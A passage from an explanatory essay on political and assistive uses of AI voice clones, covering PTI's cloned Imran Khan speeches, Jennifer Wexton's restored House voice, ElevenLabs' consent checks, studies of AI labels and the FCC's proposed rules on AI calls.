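A letter to Pakistan's top judges about Khan's health led to a similar argument in November 2026. His lawyer Salman Safdar, who wrote it, said he had taken down "every word and every sentence" during a meeting of about an hour, and that a second lawyer, Sardar Latif Khosa, had made his own notes (*Imran Khan's letter based on his exact words, not my recollection*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Both lawyers are on Khan's side, but two named witnesses with separate notes are much stronger evidence of Khan's words than anything PTI described for the December speech. For each cloned speech, the party could have published the notes, or at least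 named someone who had read the final script to Khan.

Forgers have also begun to fake the meetings that this kind of proof depends on. The Express Tribune's *Viral visuals of Imran Khan meeting his lawyers in Adiala jail* (2026) reports that images supposedly showing Khan with his lawyers in jail on 11 November 2026 were AI-generated. On 3 December, Geo News ran a segment titled *PTI under confusion over jailed founder Imran Khan's message from prison* (2026).

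### A silenced candidate, or words in his mouth

Ilyas defended the clone as a way "to get over the suppression" and told AFP that no PTI rally was complete without Khan. This is a better argument than Adams had, because Khan could not record anything for his party, while Adams had other ways to reach residents by phone. Khan's supporters also saw the restrictions on him as political, and voters had good reason to want to hear from the country's most popular opposition figure before an election. PTI disclosed how it had made the voice, so viewers who read the caption knew that Khan was not speaking and that the words were only based on his notes.

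PTI could also get Khan's message out without the clone. Its core committee released a written message from him on the same Monday, and a colleague could have read his notes aloud at the rally. The clone added a sense of his presence, which mattered a great deal to a party built around one man. It also made the words sound more like his own than a written statement would have, so it was more important that he had actually approved them.

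Critics can accept that Khan deserved to be heard and still object that his staff could make the clone say things he hadn't approved. A politician who delivers a speechwriter's text sees every line and can drop the ones he dislikes, but a voice clone removes that check. Staff may also have honest reasons to add things, because they know the news and he doesn't, and over time they could come to run a campaign he would not recognize. Nobody has shown that this happened with Khan, but outsiders would have had almost no way to find out if it had.

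Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told The New York Times that the speeches served "a good end" because they let a man locked up on "trumped-up charges" speak to his supporters. But he also thought they were "undermining our belief in the things we see and hear", which they could do even if PTI was honest. Dawn reported that barely a month after the December speech, Pakistani social media was full of AI voiceovers of politicians. PTI did not cause all of that, and free cloning tools would have spread anyway, but its example probably helped make such voiceovers seem normal.

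In October 2026 the Election Commission of Pakistan proposed restrictions on AI in campaigns, according to Pakistan Times' *ECP proposes curbs on deceptive AI content and deepfakes in election campaigns* (2026). Their effect on a case like Khan's would depend largely on whether a clear label is enough to keep a speech from counting as "deceptive", or whether the party must also show that the speaker approved the words.

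### Should the developer have to prove consent?

None of the main press reports on the December speech says that ElevenLabs approved it or knew about it beforehand. Khan could not have completed Voice CAPTCHA from prison, so his team probably cloned his voice with a method that did not require it.

Save Our Voices Now, Peter Caulfield's British campaign, wants to place this responsibility on the companies. It is mainly concerned with performers and victims of fraud, and its supporters include actors such as Hugh Bonneville. Caulfield says AI systems can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Hugh Bonneville among stars backing campaign against AI voice cloning*. The campaign calls on the UK government to give everyone legal ownership of their own voice and to make AI developers carry "the legal burden of proving consent". It also wants British courts to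 be able to enforce the right against any platform with UK users, wherever the platform is based.

Under that rule, ElevenLabs would need evidence that Khan had agreed, perhaps a signed statement brought out by a lawyer, rather than just a customer's promise. This would make forgery harder, and an honest party could probably meet the requirement. But a government that controls a prisoner's visitors could stop him from signing anything, and the company might then refuse to clone his voice even if he wanted it to. Proof that he consented to the clone would also not establish who approved each speech.

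### What AI labels do to voters

PTI labelled its speeches, but one study suggests that such labels do little to change how persuasive a message is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they judged the message to be or whether they meant to share it.

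Labels had more effect on misleading AI-generated images in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg et al., 2025), which reports two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Every label tested reduced belief in the claim that came with the image. But labels that only said AI had made the content did little to change how likely people said they were to engage with the post.

In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested what happens to a candidate who honestly labels AI use, which neither experiment measured. They showed about 1,000 people political ads from fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. Viewers who saw a disclaimer rated the candidate as less trustworthy and less appealing. That is discouraging for honest campaigns, because a candidate who hides AI use avoids the penalty unless someone finds out.

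These experiments were American, and none tested a jailed politician's voice. The penalty may have been smaller for Khan, since his label also reminded supporters why he couldn't speak for himself. Most campaigns can't give that reason for using AI. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos in the US midterm campaigns made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, as Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

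## Jennifer Wexton: a House speech in a restored voice

Jennifer Wexton, a Democrat from Virginia, learned in 2023 that she had progressive supranuclear palsy (PSP), a rare and incurable brain disease that affects movement and speech. Her voice became quiet and unclear, and that September she announced that she would not run for Congress again. In May 2024 she began speaking in the House through an ordinary text-to-speech app with a stock voice, according to *A neurological disease stole Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public. She told her colleagues that she was using the app to make herself easier to understand, according to a transcript from the public radio station WFDD.

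ElevenLabs staff saw her speak this way and contacted her office. The company could work from old recordings, so her aides sent it more than an hour of floor speeches and other public appearances. Within a few days it had cloned her voice as it was before the illness. Wexton had tried to make a synthetic voice with an Apple program in late 2023, but by then the disease had damaged her speech too much for it to work, according to *A neurological disorder stole her voice*, an Associated Press interview published by ABC News.

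The local Blue Ridge Leader report *Wexton shares video debuting new AI Voice Model* described the clone as "generated consensually", and TechRadar's *A US Congresswoman lost her voice to disease* said that Wexton's team supplied the recordings with her approval. Neither describes a consent form or a verification test. The best evidence of her consent is that she used the voice publicly and said she was glad to have it.

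To speak, Wexton typed on an iPad, moved the text around with a stylus and pressed play. This was slow, so the Associated Press sent her some questions before the interview to give her time to type the answers.

### The speeches

Wexton first used the clone in early July 2024 to talk with President Biden in the Oval Office, when he signed a law on Parkinson's and related diseases. She introduced it to the public in a video on 10 July. On 25 July she used it on the House floor, in a speech for Disability Pride Month. The Associated Press said this was "believed to be" the first speech there in an AI-cloned voice, while NPR reported it as the first without that qualification. The Latin Times (2024) reported that she used the AI voice again for her farewell speech on 17 December.

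In the July speech she told the House that she could no longer make impassioned, impromptu speeches, and that she now used "this very impressive AI recreation of my voice" for public speaking. She also said she used to change the channel when her campaign ads came on, but had cried with joy when she heard the clone. Because she disclosed the clone in the speech itself, it would have been hard to hear the whole speech without learning that the voice was synthetic.

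WFDD's transcript labels her two artificial voices differently. It puts a passage spoken through the stock app under her name, and the clone's first passage under "AI-generated voice", with a note that it is speaking as Wexton. The transcribers presumably identified the clone as AI-generated because a radio listener might mistake it for her natural voice, which wouldn't happen with the stock one.

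The press reports do not explain the House's basis for allowing the iPad. House rules at the time barred mobile devices on the floor only if they impaired decorum, and Wexton had already used a stock voice there for two months. A rule for AI voices would need to distinguish a member playing her own words from someone else playing words on a member's behalf.

### What the clone added, and where it fell short

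The stock app already let Wexton's colleagues understand her, but she said the clone "reminds listeners that I am still me". Jori Fleisher, a doctor who directs a PSP clinic, told the Associated Press that a computer-like voice adds to the stigma of neurological disease, and that patients often withdraw from other people as a result. On this view, the clone may also affect whether Wexton keeps talking to people at all.

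A disability advocate could still worry about how much importance this places on sounding natural. After she began using the stock app, Wexton said that the words of people who cannot use their voices in the same way are not "less ours or any less important to hear". If listeners take a speaker more seriously once she sounds like her old self, the clone helps her but does not reduce their prejudice against robotic voices.

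The clone also made everything sound "like some big proclamation", because the recordings came from speeches and public events. Her two sons disliked this, and she joked that she did not use the clone to ask her husband for the ketchup. "At the end of the day, it will never be me," Wexton said. She still had to type every sentence first, so the clone could not restore her quick replies in debate.

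### Why so few people objected

The reaction was overwhelmingly warm. Don Beyer, a fellow Virginia Democrat, called the cloned voice "a good deepfake", then corrected himself and said it was "not really a fake". Barbara Comstock, the Republican Wexton defeated in 2018, said she was thrilled for her. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, found the clone moving and supported this use, but warned that stories like Wexton's were no reason to ignore the harm voice cloning does elsewhere.

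Some of this was sympathy for a popular colleague with a terrible disease. But Wexton's use also avoided the main complaints about Adams and Khan. She was in the room, so nobody had to take an aide's word that she was taking part. She typed the words, or at least had them in front of her before she pressed play, which may not have been true of Khan. The clone spoke English in her former voice, so unlike Adams's Mandarin, it did not suggest an ability she had never had.

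Wexton's presence was probably the strongest evidence that the words were hers, because the same audio without video would prove very little about who wrote it. Her advisers limited access to the voice to three people and tightened security on the program to guard against misuse. Wexton also said that Congress had to take steps against deepfakes.

### Checking consent when the speaker cannot read aloud

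ElevenLabs usually verifies a professional clone with a live reading, which is little use to someone in Wexton's position. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises people who fail this check to make sure their live recording sounds similar to the audio they uploaded, which she could no longer do.

In August 2024, the month after Wexton's floor speech, ElevenLabs launched its Impact Program, which gives free licences to people with permanent speech loss, according to Kowalczuk's *Help someone speak again*. ElevenLabs' *Expanding access* lists PSP among the conditions. On its page about the program, the company says it has provided more than 7,000 clones to people with such conditions and lists more than 800 nonprofit partners.

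A patient goes through two separate checks. In the first, a partner charity decides whether the patient gets a free licence. The applicant emails the charity medical evidence and the name of a speech therapist or other health professional, and gets an answer within a day or two, according to the International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations' *How To Apply for the ElevenLabs Impact Program* (2026). ElevenLabs does not see these documents.

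The second check is on whose voice it is, and the company does ask for documents for this one. *How to make an ElevenLabs professional voice clone* (2026), a guide by the New Zealand partner TalkLink, tells people to choose "manual verification" and upload three documents if the live reading fails or their voice has changed since the recordings. The Scott-Morgan Foundation's older *FAQs* lists the same three documents and specifies that the applicant must complete and sign the form.

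| Document | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID | Who the applicant is | Whether the old recordings are of that person |
| Medical evidence | Why the applicant cannot match the recordings | Whether the applicant wants a clone |
| Signed consent form | That the applicant agreed to the clone | Whether the applicant approves what it later says |

This is a reasonable substitute for reading aloud. A signed form records agreement more directly than a voice match does, but it does less to show that the recordings are of the person who agreed. ElevenLabs staff could compare a member of Congress's audio with public footage in a few minutes, but they would have little to compare it with for a private person whose only recordings are old voicemails. A relative with the patient's passport and medical letters could also fill in the form, and the guides do not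 describe a call or meeting to confirm that the patient agrees.

Wexton's clone predates the program, so these steps do not show how ElevenLabs checked her consent. The company dealt directly with her office and could see her use the voice in public soon after, which is better evidence of consent than most applicants can offer.

### A gift to a legislator

ElevenLabs approached Wexton while Congress was debating how to regulate AI, and the clone brought the company much favourable publicity. Sam Sklar of ElevenLabs told NPR that the company hoped her story would show others what was possible "so they can take advantage". The Blue Ridge Leader's report on the first video listed the company's press address for questions about the technology. Later that year, in a post about election safety, ElevenLabs cited its help for lawmakers who had lost their voices.

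None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. The Associated Press and NPR reports do not mention who paid for the clone, or whether anyone did. Bridging Voice, a US charity that works with the company, values a free licence of the kind it now arranges at $1,200 a year. House rules at the time generally barred members from accepting gifts worth $50 or more, but they listed exceptions and let the Ethics Committee grant waivers. A free clone would therefore have needed an exception or a waiver, and a sick member's speech aid seems a good candidate for one.

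Wexton does not seem to have gone easy on the industry in return for her new voice. In the interview where she praised it, she also called the technology potentially dangerous and asked for more guardrails. After the first video, she had texted friends that AI "isn't entirely evil, just mostly". She was about to leave Congress, so the company had little to gain from her future votes. It gained more from the story, which linked its product with a sympathetic user when many people knew it from the fake Biden call six months earlier.

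### When the owner can no longer direct the voice

PSP gets worse over time, so a person who can type today may not be able to later. The clone will still read out whatever someone enters. Listeners could not tell from the sound alone whether Wexton, an aide or a relative had typed a sentence, so, like Khan's supporters, they would have to rely on the people around the speaker.

Under its current terms of service, ElevenLabs (2026) lets one person use the service on behalf of another if they are authorized to accept the terms for that person. A spouse with a power of attorney would presumably qualify, but might not know what the account's owner would want to say, and ElevenLabs makes the user responsible for reviewing what the software produces. The terms also forbid users to share their individual login, so a team like Wexton's would now need another way to give three people access.

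The account holder can ask ElevenLabs to delete a clone and can opt out of having recordings used for future training. But the licence the user grants over the recordings and the voice is "perpetual and irrevocable". It allows ElevenLabs to use them to improve its services and develop new ones, though the company promises not to sell the voice on its own without permission. If aides or relatives upload the recordings, they may be granting that licence over someone else's voice.

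ElevenLabs states in its help pages that users cannot export their voice clones, which work only on its service. Other speech apps can connect to a clone, but only over the internet, so a patient who loses the connection or the account can't use the voice. The Scott-Morgan Foundation recommends that people with ALS, another disease that takes away speech, also make a traditional synthetic voice, which sounds flatter but runs on the device itself.

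Bridging Voice assures patients that they "stay in control" of how their voice is used. That is true while they can type, or can at least tell someone to stop. The safest way to cover the period after that would be for patients to write down in advance who may use the voice, for what purposes and when to delete it. A politician could use such a document to rule out new public statements but still let family use the voice at home.

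### The FCC's proposal on AI calls

If Wexton had used her cloned voice to phone a stranger without prior consent, she might have broken the same robocall rules that applied to Adams's calls. The FCC had held that those rules still apply when a live operator selects recorded messages during a call, which is rather similar to typing each sentence and pressing play.

The FCC proposed to fix this in August 2024, in the same document in which it proposed new disclosure duties for everyone else. Its main terms were these:

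- **Disclosure in the call.** A caller using an AI-generated voice would have to say so clearly at the beginning.
- **Disclosure when asking for consent.** A caller would have to tell people that their consent to artificial-voice calls may include AI-generated ones.
- **Exemption for disability.** People with speech or hearing disabilities could call through an artificial voice without prior consent, and without the identification that robocalls must carry.
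- **Limits on the exemption.** The calls could not contain advertising or telemarketing. The caller would not have to prove a disability, and there would be no cap on the number of calls.

The FCC thought requiring proof would be burdensome and intrusive, and it had no evidence of abuse. It expected few such calls, mostly to friends and family, with the disabled person "present and communicating". A politician with a speech disability, however, might also want to send a recorded message to 50,000 voters. A campaign message is not necessarily an advertisement under the law, so the exemption might cover it unless the FCC strictly required the caller to be present. The agency asked for comments on how to prevent abuse and whether some kinds of call should also be exempt from the disclosure requirement.

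The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, supported the disclosure duty in its comments. It also wanted callers to get explicit consent from the people they call whenever they use a clone of a specific person's voice. Without an exception for disability, that rule would apply to someone like Wexton, whose assistive voice is a clone of her own.

The FCC had not made the proposal a binding rule by May 2026, according to CallSphere (2026), a company that sells AI phone agents. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the agency to loosen the law so that political groups could make unsolicited calls to mobile phones in artificial voices, including AI ones. It argued that this would help them reach voters in more languages, much as Adams had argued for his own calls, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*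 (2026). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Comments on the request closed on 19 October, and an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to move it toward an order, as reported in EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).
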